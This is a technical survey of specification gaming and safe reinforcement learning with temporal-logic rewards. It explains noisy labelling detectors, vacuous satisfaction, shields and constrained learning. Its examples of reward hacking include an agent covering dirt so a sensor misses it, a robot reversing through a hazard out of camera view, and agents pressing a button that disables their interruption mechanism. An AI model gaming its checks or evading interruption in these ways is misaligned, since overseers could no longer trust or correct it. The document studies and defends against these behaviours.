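Some robustness rewards hide a hazard violation when the margin is worse elsewhere. These cases are in the same category as the dropped parcel, because the labels already show that the run fails. For liveness requirements such as F delivered, the questions apply to the run that the policy would produce if it continued forever.

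A run that fails as labelled doesn't prove that the translation is at fault. If the floor is slippery, even the best policy sometimes enters the hazard zone. The translation is at fault only if it favours the policy that produced the run over one that satisfies the formula, as labelled, more often. In the fourth combination, the detector raises a false alarm, so a run that would satisfy the formula with true labels fails as labelled.

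Whether a fault lies in the labelling or the formula depends on what the propositions mean. If the designer defines *hazard* as "the camera sees yellow markings", the labels are correct by definition even when the robot reverses into the zone without seeing the markings, so the fault is in the formula. It is therefore better to define propositions by what is true in the warehouse than by what a sensor reports. A program can check whether the labels satisfy the formula by running the automaton, but someone has to find out what really happened to check whether the events themselves satisfy it.

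### Detectors that make mistakes

Even a good detector can be unreliable about rare events. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues consider an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell and the sensor fires, the probability that there really is coffee is only

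0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

The agent keeps a probability for each state of its reward machine and updates these probabilities after every reading. Its reward is the change in the probability that the task is complete, minus the change in the probability that it has failed. When several sensors are noisy, false readings slowly raise the probability of completion while the agent wanders, so it earns some reward without delivering any coffee. The episode ends once the probability that the task is over reaches 50%. In this test, agents with a correct hand-written machine did worse than agents that had learned a machine from noisy data, because the learned machine slowed this false rise in probability.

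Longer tasks are more vulnerable to noisy labels. With sensors at 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of runs. An earlier method that assumes labels are correct did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors, but substantially worse with noisy ones. Using a simple cut-off to filter readings is also fragile, because the result depends on where the cut-off is set. At 80% confidence, accepting readings with a probability above 0.7 worked, while a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every reading and the agent learned no machine.

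Those agents mostly just performed worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, found behaviour that looks more like exploitation. Their agents received correct rewards during training but had to work out the reward machine's state from a noisy detector. They compared three ways of doing this:

- Treat the detector's best guess at each step as fact.
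- Keep a probability for each machine state, and update it as if errors at different steps were independent.
- Train a model to predict the machine's state from the whole history.

In one task, an agent had to drive to a package and return home without running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed into the intersection. Agents that treated guesses as facts often reversed through the red light to save time. This didn't count as a violation under their own labels, so the fault lies in the labelling function, as it does when the delivery robot reverses through the hazard zone.

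In another task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but couldn't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Agents that assumed their errors were independent from one dig to the next dug in the same cell repeatedly. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, these agents calculate the probability of having found some as 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, or 97% after ten. The true probability stays at 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. In a third task, similar agents stayed in the foyer of a house instead of cleaning the kitchen, while their estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

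The training rewards were correct, so they gave these agents no incentive to fool the detector. The error was in the agents' estimates of the machine state, which were their only way to judge their progress. If the reward had been computed from those estimates, the robot that dug ten times in one cell would have received nearly the full reward at the depot.

Agents that predicted the machine's state from the whole history did about as well as agents with perfect labels. But Li and colleagues trained the prediction model on 2,000 episodes with the true machine states attached, so this remedy requires someone to know the true labels at least during training.

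A detector's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose the hazard zone has 20 cells and the detector always misses one of them. It is right in 95% of the zone, but a route that crosses the zone only through that cell looks safe every time. An agent that tries many routes and keeps the one with the highest reward will tend to find it. If the detector missed cells at random at the same rate, it would flag the hazard on at least some crossings.

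### Hiding dirt from a sensor

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5×5 gridworld to show an agent exploiting a sensor. The grid has four dirty cells and a bin, and the agent can either vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells where the sensor detects no dirt, but the sensor can't detect dirt under rugs. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

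Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered all the dirt and one that delivered it. The covering policy had an average proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the delivering policy had 23.9 and 3.6. The proxy therefore gave almost no reason to choose the delivering policy, which also takes many more steps to discover. An agent trained on the proxy for 500 episodes ended up covering two patches of dirt and delivering none, for a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

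A proxy reward of 23 means that three of the four dirty cells no longer looked dirty. Only two were covered, so the agent must have picked up the third patch and carried it until the episode ended, although Osei lists only two exploited patches. The experiment doesn't use temporal logic, but the requirement that each cell is eventually clean is easy to write as a formula, and the two exploits then reveal different faults. Covering a cell exploits the labelling function, which labels the cell clean while it is still dirty. Picking up the dirt really does clean the cell, so the fault there is in the formula, which doesn't require the dirt to reach the bin.

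Osei then trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. It no longer covered anything and achieved a true reward of 2 out of 4, with the same proxy reward of 23. But this agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Some evidence suggests that the penalty wasn't enough. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The final agent still incurred one penalty for undelivered dirt, although Osei writes that it had stopped abandoning dirt.

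In this environment, the total gain in proxy reward equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so a hard cap of K such events would guarantee that deliveries in every episode are at least the proxy gain minus K. But the penalty requires detecting when dirt is covered, and a designer who can do that could correct the sensor's labels directly. The designer also has to know the exploits in advance to penalise them.

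### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

The robot that blocks the call button satisfies G(request → F delivered) because it prevents any requests, and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Researchers in model checking, which tests whether a system satisfies a formula, call this vacuous satisfaction.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts the history of vacuity detection. Beer and colleagues described vacuity in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. In 2003 Kupferman and Vardi formalised it as the case where a formula holds although some part of it doesn't affect the outcome. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity after a formula passes.

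According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beer and colleagues call a formula vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula does not change whether the system satisfies the whole. For the delivery robot, it is enough to replace "F delivered" with "false", the hardest replacement to satisfy. The formula becomes G(request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request. If the system satisfies that too, deliveries did not affect the result. *LASA* (2025) restates a theorem that the time needed to check a whole formula for vacuity is at most about the time for ordinary model checking multiplied by the formula's length.

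In model checking, the system is fixed, so vacuity usually points to a mistake in the formula or the model, but a reinforcement learning agent chooses its own behaviour and can make a formula vacuous. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measured how often this happens by applying the replacement test to each successful run of a learned policy. In a frozen-lake gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever stepped on an activation square, visit a reset square later. One eight-move path visits both squares and another of the same length avoids the activation square, so the two have the same reward and satisfaction probability.

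Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula tended to take the vacuous path. Over 50 training runs, the share of their successful runs that satisfied the reset clause vacuously was on average 24 percentage points higher than for comparable policies. With potential-based shaping, the share was about 17 points lower. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference comes from how the agents learned. In a taxi task with a similar maintenance clause, every learned policy avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit.

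Avoiding a rule's condition is sometimes what the designer wants. If a rule says that a robot must clean up whatever it spills, the best robot never spills anything. Blocking the call button is gaming because people want to make requests. In both cases, though, nobody can tell from the runs what the policy would do if the condition arose. Bacchiani recommends tests that force it to arise, which for the delivery robot would mean pressing the button and watching what the robot does.

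Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause, training again and checking whether the behaviour changes can mislead designers. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both rewards. Any difference between the two trained agents may only reflect which optimal policy each happened to learn.

Repairing the formula also takes care. Adding GF request, so that requests must keep coming, would make the robot responsible for how often people want deliveries. A robot that can reach the button could also press it and serve its own requests. Requiring the robot to keep the button accessible at all times is better, but the designer has to think of it.

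A similar problem arises when AI systems write the specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. These specifications describe a program's inputs and outputs and contain no temporal operators. The verifier checks that the program meets its specification, but every program meets "ensures true", which places no constraint on the output. "Requires false" also passes, because no input meets the condition, just as no request ever reaches the robot that blocks the button.

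Huang and colleagues' reward gives up to 0.2 for a specification that compiles, another 0.3 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.5 for rejecting wrong outputs. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, for example, the specification should reject 100 as the answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Without a safeguard, the trivial specification "ensures true" would earn 0.5, while a meaningful attempt that fails verification earns 0.2. The reward is therefore zero for trivial specifications, and also when the model changes the program or adds assumptions that bypass the proof.

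Both parts of the reward mattered. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote weaker specifications, which rejected 19% of wrong outputs instead of 22%. Without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected 29%, but the verifier accepted fewer of them than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected wrong outputs but that it couldn't prove.

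### What a perfect translation or a hard constraint would fix

When the labels and the formula are correct, rewarding an agent for satisfying the formula can remove an exploit. Bacchiani also tested a gridworld in which an agent can press a button that disables its interruption mechanism. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs, while agents whose reward came from a formula that forbids pressing it avoided it in all 50.

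A perfect translation, which ranks every policy by its satisfaction probability as labelled, would likewise stop the delivery robot from dropping its parcel, but it could make the other two failures more likely. Suppose 2% of attempted deliveries fail. A robot that tries to deliver on a single request then satisfies the request formula with probability 0.98, whereas one that blocks the button satisfies it with probability 1. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability must therefore prefer to block the button. Similarly, if the route around the hazard zone carries a small risk of slipping into the zone in view of the camera, reversing through the zone unseen gives a higher satisfaction probability as labelled.

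A hard constraint is a requirement that must be met no matter how much reward a violation would bring. It would stop the robot from committing a detectable violation to make more deliveries. But it relies on the same labels and the same formula, so the robot could still reverse through the hazard zone or block the button without breaking it. Shields that depend on the labels to decide which actions to block have the same limitation.

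A designer can reduce the labelling problem by counting a cell as hazardous whenever the camera can't see it. The robot would then break G ¬hazard by reversing into any cell out of view, even a safe one, so it would have to turn round first. Adjusting the detector doesn't help with the blocked button, because every label in that run is correct.

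## Shields that block actions before they break the specification

A shield is a component between an agent and its environment that blocks actions that could lead to a violation. The agent still maximises the reward its designer chose, but that reward no longer needs a penalty for entering the hazard zone, so extra deliveries can't make up for an entry. A shield can also work from the first step of training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to incur some first. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety properties on running systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning.

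### Building a shield for a small warehouse

Shielding requires a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. It first turns the formula into an automaton, which for G ¬hazard has the states "intact" and "broken". A requirement with a deadline is also a safety property, so a shield can enforce it if the automaton counts time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

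The model lists what can happen after each action, but not how likely each outcome is. It has to allow everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the parcels or the temperature, so it is often much smaller than the full MDP.

Here is a warehouse with ten cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
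| North row | station A | dry | oily | oily | hazard |
| South row | dry | dry | dry | dry | station B |

The robot can stay where it is or move one cell in any of the four directions. Every action works on a dry floor, but on an oily floor the robot may slide one cell east instead, whatever it tried to do.

The next step turns the automaton and the model into a game. In each turn, the robot chooses an action and an opponent chooses one of its possible outcomes. The robot wins if it never enters the hazard zone, so a winning strategy has to work even if the robot slides every time. An algorithm solves the game backwards:

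1. Mark the hazard cell.
2. Mark every cell where, whatever the robot does, the opponent can move it to a marked cell. This adds the oily cell in column 4.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. The second pass adds the oily cell in column 3. The third adds nothing, because in column 2 the robot can simply stay on the dry floor.

The seven unmarked cells form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this region. It therefore blocks "east" in column 2 of the north row, and "north" in columns 3, 4 and 5 of the south row. The robot can still patrol between A and B along the south row. Computing the winning region takes time proportional to the size of the game.

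The shield stops the robot at column 2, well before the hazard, because after that it may be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car driving towards a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies cases where the danger depends on more than position. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but not if moving fast. The paper proves that a shield enforcing a limit on acceleration has to store the last two positions, while the standard construction stores three. In a warehouse of 100 cells, two positions give 10,000 possible histories and three give a million.

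A classical shield of this kind guarantees that any policy behind it is safe and that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Both guarantees depend on correct labels and a correct model. If column 2 were oily too, this shield would let the robot wait there, one slide away from a cell the shield treats as dangerous.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm has to be able to limit its choice to that list, which some versions of common algorithms can do. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm but can interfere with learning.

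Suppose the robot is in column 2 of the north row and tries to go east. The post-shield sends it south instead, where it reaches station B and earns a reward. If the learner credits the reward to "east", it learns to favor going east from there. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the robot actually took. They also suggest replacing a blocked action with a similar one, or with the agent's second choice, so that the corrections disrupt exploration less.

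*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that adds either kind of shield to standard training code. Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two small gridworlds, one where the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava and one where it had to avoid a patrolling adversary. On the slippery tiles, shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second gridworld, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

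### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks an action even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a violation. In 2020 Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields, which allow some risk. The usual definition of an action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold.

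If the robot slides in one out of ten steps on the oily floor, a shield with a 5% threshold makes these decisions:

| Position | Action | Risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row, column 2 | east | 1% | yes |
| North row, column 3 | south or west | 1% | yes |
| North row, column 3 | stay | 1.9% | yes |
| North row, column 3 | east | 10% | no |
| North row, column 4 | south | 10% | no |
| South row, column 4 | north | 10% | no |

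In column 4 of the north row, every action has a risk of at least 10%, so the shield allows none of them. TempestPy then picks the least risky action, "south".

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. A robot that cuts across column 3 of the north row on every round takes a 1% risk each time, and has a 63% chance of entering the hazard zone at least once in 100 rounds. The shield never blocks this move, because each time the robot could still behave safely from then on. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. The alternative is to forbid risks because of earlier ones, but they note that this tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it penalizes the agent for past risks that caused no harm.

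Probabilistic shields also limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Over an endless run, any recurring risk would eventually lead to a violation, so the shield would be almost as strict as a classical one.

### Why no probabilistic shield can have both guarantees

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a shield can keep the total probability of a violation below a limit. It first shows that the δ-shields of Jansen and colleagues do not ensure this. A δ-shield compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice that minimum.

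In their example, the agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Each choice offers a safe action and one that adds a 10% risk. Taking the risky action once raises the total to 19%, which is less than twice the minimum, so the δ-shield allows it both times. An agent that takes the risky action both times has a 27.1% chance of a violation, which would exceed a designer's limit of 20%. If the minimum risk is zero, the same shield allows no risk, because twice zero is zero.

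Their main negative result is that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield that is both safe and fully permissive. A shield is safe if every policy behind it stays within the limit, and fully permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. A warehouse version of the proof needs only five states. The robot starts at a door that leads to junction 1 or junction 2 with equal probability. Each junction has a safe route and a shortcut with a 20% risk of entering the hazard zone, and the limit is 10%.

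A robot that takes the shortcut at only one junction has a total risk of 10%, which is acceptable, but one that takes it at both has a risk of 20%, which is too high. When the robot heads for the shortcut at junction 1, whether the shield should block it depends on what the robot would do at junction 2, and the shield has data only on what has happened so far in this run. A shield that allows the shortcut at both junctions is therefore unsafe, while one that blocks it at either junction interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

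Heck and colleagues then define shields with weaker guarantees:

- An optimistic shield calculates the risk as if the robot would have taken the safe route at the other junction. It allows both shortcuts, so the total can reach 20%.
- A pessimistic shield calculates it as if the robot would have taken the shortcut there. It blocks both.
- A saturated shield is safe and can't allow any further policies without becoming unsafe. One such shield allows the shortcut at junction 1 and blocks it at junction 2.

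A saturated shield provably always exists, but there are usually many, so someone has to choose. One algorithm starts with a classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It allows each choice if the worst policy the shield would then permit is still within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because allowing an unimportant risk early can prevent the shield from allowing a useful one later.

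The shield can also learn from new runs, but it has to update between them. If it updated during a run, it would allow the shortcut at whichever junction the robot reached, and the total risk would again be 20%.

The experiments covered four models, three agents and three limits. A variant of the δ-shield that allows a fixed amount of extra risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. These four cases show the range of results, with the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed in brackets:

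| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Classical shield | δ-shield with fixed extra risk | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, greedy agent, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power management, greedy agent, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, greedy agent, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone delivery, random agent, 20% | 96.2% | 0% (72%) | 5.2% (84%) | 0% (72%) |

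The new shield uses the permitted risk well when the agent behaves consistently. With the random agent, it was no more permissive than the classical shield, whereas the δ-shield was more permissive and happened to stay within the risk limit. Most of the shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. Even the slowest version answered about 700 queries a second. However, the method requires exact transition probabilities.

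### When the probabilities are unknown

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a shield can be built on estimates from data, but these are unreliable for rare events. If a floor tile sends the robot into the hazard zone once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in 1,000 trials. The estimated probability is then zero, and the shield treats the tile as safe.

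Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence, and build the shield for the worst values in the intervals. Suppose the warehouse has 1,200 possible transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct. After 1,000 trials without a slide, the interval for that tile runs from 0 to about 1.1%. After 20,000 trials with the expected 20 slides, it runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. The shield starts strict and becomes more permissive as data accumulate.

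The shield also keeps a "violation budget", which is the probability of a violation that it can still permit. The agent has to divide this budget among the possible next states before it knows which one it will reach. At the door to the two junctions, it could assign 20% to junction 1 and nothing to junction 2, which averages to the permitted 10%. This division gives the shield the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof, namely what the agent intends to do in the branch it doesn't visit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that every policy the shield allows is safe and that, under some technical conditions, the agent can get almost as much reward as the best safe policy for the worst-case model. However, the agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act.

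The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a small Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required satisfaction probability wherever the researchers could build them, but with few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Shields built on simple estimates often missed the requirement at small and medium sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards.

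Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure. The proof is therefore better evidence of safety than the test runs. The proof requires samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take these samples from a simulator, since a real robot would have to enter the hazard zone to collect them.

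### Learning a backup policy instead of a model

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns about safety while it learns the task. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. Before the agent carries out an action from the task policy, a shield estimates the risk of taking that action and then switching to the backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

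The method has three modes. The first requires the exact transition probabilities, the second estimates them from experience, and the third learns the risk of each action without a model. Only the first is meant to be safe from the start of training. In the second, safety depends on trying every action in every state often enough, and the required number of tries grows quickly. For a warehouse with 100 cells and four actions, where violations can take up to 20 steps to appear, the formula gives about 360 billion tries of each action in each state, up to a constant factor, for 95% confidence and errors below 0.1%. The third mode's guarantee holds only in the limit.

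To keep the total risk below a limit ε, the shield sets a risk allowance for each step, and the allowances add up to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that this is enough if the backup policy's risk at the start is also below ε. The theorem is false as stated, because the unavoidable risk can be nearly ε and the task policy can then add nearly ε more within the allowances. Suppose the limit is 10% over ten steps, or 1% per step. If the first step carries an unavoidable 9% risk and the task policy takes a 0.9% risk at each of the remaining nine steps, the shield allows every action, but the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.991⁹ ≈ 16%. The total always stays below 2ε, and subtracting the unavoidable risk from ε before setting the allowances would fix the theorem.

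They compared the first mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that makes the agent divide a budget among next states:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
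| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly short of the requirement once, within the margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to its simpler choices. In tests without known probabilities, the other two modes met the requirement in almost all environments, and most of the exceptions had larger state spaces. A version with neural networks also learned from screen images to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned more reward than the baselines and had a low violation rate.

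### When an assumption fails

A classical shield can prevent violations of G ¬hazard but can't make the robot visit station A, since a robot that stands still forever never enters the hazard. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem using GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the system guarantees the following". The guarantees can include liveness requirements such as GF A. The shield blocks any action after which the environment could make the guarantees unachievable, such as driving down a one-way ramp away from A. But it doesn't force the robot to go to A, so the reward is still needed for that.

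*Follow the STARs* (2025) develops shields for the wider class of ω-regular objectives, which includes GF A. It notes that keeping the specification out of the policy has another advantage: if the manager closes part of the warehouse, the designer can recompute the shield without retraining the robot. However, a robot trained on the old route may keep trying to take it.

Georgescu and colleagues focus on what happens when an assumption behind a shield is wrong. Their main example is a mine pump that must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and must be off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, so the shield has no action it can allow.

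When the system detects a broken assumption, it weakens the assumption to fit what happened and checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, it weakens them too and builds a new shield. For the pump, it changed the first rule to "run after high water unless there is methane".

The researchers trained agents while the assumption held and then tested them in an environment that broke it. The static shield here enforced both rules but let the agent's action through when no action satisfied them:

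| Method | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent with a static shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with an adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

Two constrained-learning methods, which limit expected costs instead of blocking actions, also succeeded in training, but after the change they succeeded in only 1% of cases. In Seaquest, the researchers made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The success rate with a static shield fell from 100% to 0%, while with the adaptive shield it stayed at 100%. The constrained methods also stayed at 100% but earned only about 20 points, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield.

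"Success" here means satisfying the repaired rules. In the mine, the repair also ranked avoiding an explosion above avoiding a flood. The owner probably wants that ranking, but it wasn't in the original specification, and a program could equally well have kept the pump running despite the methane. The system outputs each change in readable form, so a person can check it.

### Deadlines and moving targets

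In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) make the robot go where it has to. They use STL formulas with deadlines, such as "visit a charger in every window of 90 steps". The formula stays the same, but the chargers can move in ways the robot can't predict.

The method calculates how much time the robot has to spare. Suppose the charger is 40 m away and the deadline is 60 steps away. The robot can move 1 m per step, but disturbances may reduce that by 0.1 m, and the charger may move away at 0.2 m per step. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 m at 0.9 m per step, which takes about 58 steps and leaves about two to spare. As this margin shrinks, the controller adds a growing correction to the agent's chosen movement to steer the robot towards the charger. Until then, the agent is free to pursue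 its reward.

In simulation, the robot satisfied the 90-step charging rule in 99.56% of episodes during training. A harder specification also required it to reach two randomly moving targets within fixed time windows and stay at each for ten steps. The robot satisfied this specification in 95.2% of episodes. Under both specifications, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward.

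Most failures were late arrivals, which Yüksel and colleagues describe as extending the deadline instead of failing the task. Under STL, however, a missed deadline is a violation, and a robot whose battery runs out one step from the charger never reaches it. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but it depends on how far the controller relaxes the constraint as the robot moves, so the maximum delay isn't known in advance. The method also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, so a vehicle that has to turn would need a different calculation.

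### What happens without the shield

A policy that is safe behind a shield may have learned very little about safety. With a pre-shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so it has no experience of what they lead to. Its value estimates for those actions depend on their starting values or on how a neural network generalizes from other actions. A post-shield that credits the reward to the proposed action can be worse. The robot that earned a reward after trying to go east from column 2 has learned to go east, and without the shield it drives onto the oil.

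The override rate, the share of steps at which the shield replaces the agent's action, gives some indication of how common this is. In Georgescu and colleagues' mine, the agents trained behind a shield and succeeded every time in training. During testing, the adaptive shield still replaced 19% of the trained agent's actions, and the static shield replaced 40%. The test environment differed from the training environment, so some of the overrides may reflect the change rather than a bad habit. Removing the shield in the original environment and counting the violations would be a more direct test.

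Goodall and Belardinelli report a related problem from earlier work on robots. If a shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the task policy can get stuck proposing them because they earned high rewards. They address this by assigning a value of zero to every blocked action when updating the task policy. If all rewards are zero or positive, a blocked action then never has a higher value than an allowed one, and it has a lower value whenever the allowed action leads to a positive reward.

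Giving blocked actions a reward of 0 backfires if rewards can be negative. An allowed action worth −20 then earns less than a blocked one, so the agent learns to propose actions the shield forbids. The proof requires non-negative rewards, but the returns reported for the media-streaming task are negative, so a designer would have to shift such rewards upwards before training. Even then, the policy learns to avoid only what the shield blocked, so it doesn't learn to avoid violations that the shield's model and labels fail to capture.

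## Constrained and lexicographic learning, and how they compare with shields

A shield enforces a safety requirement from outside, whatever the agent has learned. Constrained and lexicographic learning put the requirement inside the learning algorithm, as a separate quantity that the agent estimates alongside its reward. Most of these methods need no model of the environment, but the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. Some can handle requirements like "keep visiting A and B" as well as "never enter the hazard zone".

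### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP, a framework that Altman set out in a 1999 book, has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected total reward J_r among the policies π whose expected total cost J_c stays within a limit d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

For G ¬hazard, the automaton can supply the cost, which is 1 when it moves from "intact" to "broken" and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, J_c(π) is then the probability of a violation, so d = 0.05 allows violations in up to 5% of runs.

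Suppose the only route between stations A and B runs past the hazard zone, and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping into the zone on each crossing. A shift lasts for up to 100 crossings, and each completed crossing earns a reward of 1. A slip ends the shift, and the robot may also stop at any time. Each attempt is 999 times as likely to succeed as to end in a slip, so the expected number of completed crossings is 999 times the probability of a slip during the shift, under any stopping rule. A robot that never stops early has a 9.5% chance of slipping and completes about 95 crossings on average. If the chance of slipping is limited to 5%, the robot can complete at most about 50 crossings on average.

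Most algorithms handle the limit through the Lagrangian, which subtracts a price μ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, μ) = J_r(π) − μ(J_c(π) − d)

The term μd is the same for every policy. If reward and cost use the same discount factor, maximising L for a fixed μ therefore means maximising the expected total of r − μc, where r and c are the reward and cost at each step. This is an ordinary scalar reward with a penalty of μ for each violation. The robot makes all 100 crossings if μ is below 999 and none if μ is above 999. At exactly 999, every policy has the same value, including those that break the limit, so no fixed multiplier singles out the policies that complete 50 crossings.

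A coin game from Hahn and colleagues has the same structure. The agent may flip two coins together up to four times. The first coin lands heads one time in twelve, and the second one time in four. The two objectives are that the first coin never lands heads and that the second lands heads at least once. With equal weights, the agent learned to flip four times and met the objectives with probabilities 0.71 and 0.68. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it flipped twice and met them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.44. If the designer instead requires a probability of at least 0.80 for the first objective, the best policy flips twice in about 42% of games and three times in the rest. No pair of weights makes that mixture the only optimal policy.

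### What adjusting the multiplier gains

Lagrangian methods therefore change the multiplier during training. After each round, the algorithm raises μ if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is below the limit. Each change is a small multiple of the gap between the two. In the warehouse, μ starts at 0 and the robot makes every crossing. Its 9.5% risk exceeds the 5% limit, so μ rises until it passes 999. The robot then stops crossing, its cost drops to zero and μ comes back down.

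The algorithm finds the penalty of 999 without being told how often the robot slips. If the robot slipped once in 100 crossings, μ would settle around 99. This is clearly better than having the designer guess the penalty, because the warehouse owner can interpret a limit such as "5% of shifts" but not a penalty of 999.

The multiplier converges more easily than the policy. Here the robot alternates between making every crossing and making none. Its risk averages 5% over many rounds, but the final policy has a risk of either 9.5% or zero, depending on when training stops.

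With a limit of zero, μ can only rise, and it stops rising once the robot stops entering the hazard zone. The method in effect searches automatically for a large enough penalty, but each increase requires a violation. If each entry adds 10 to μ, the robot has to enter the hazard zone 100 times before it learns to stay out.

### Why single runs still violate the requirement

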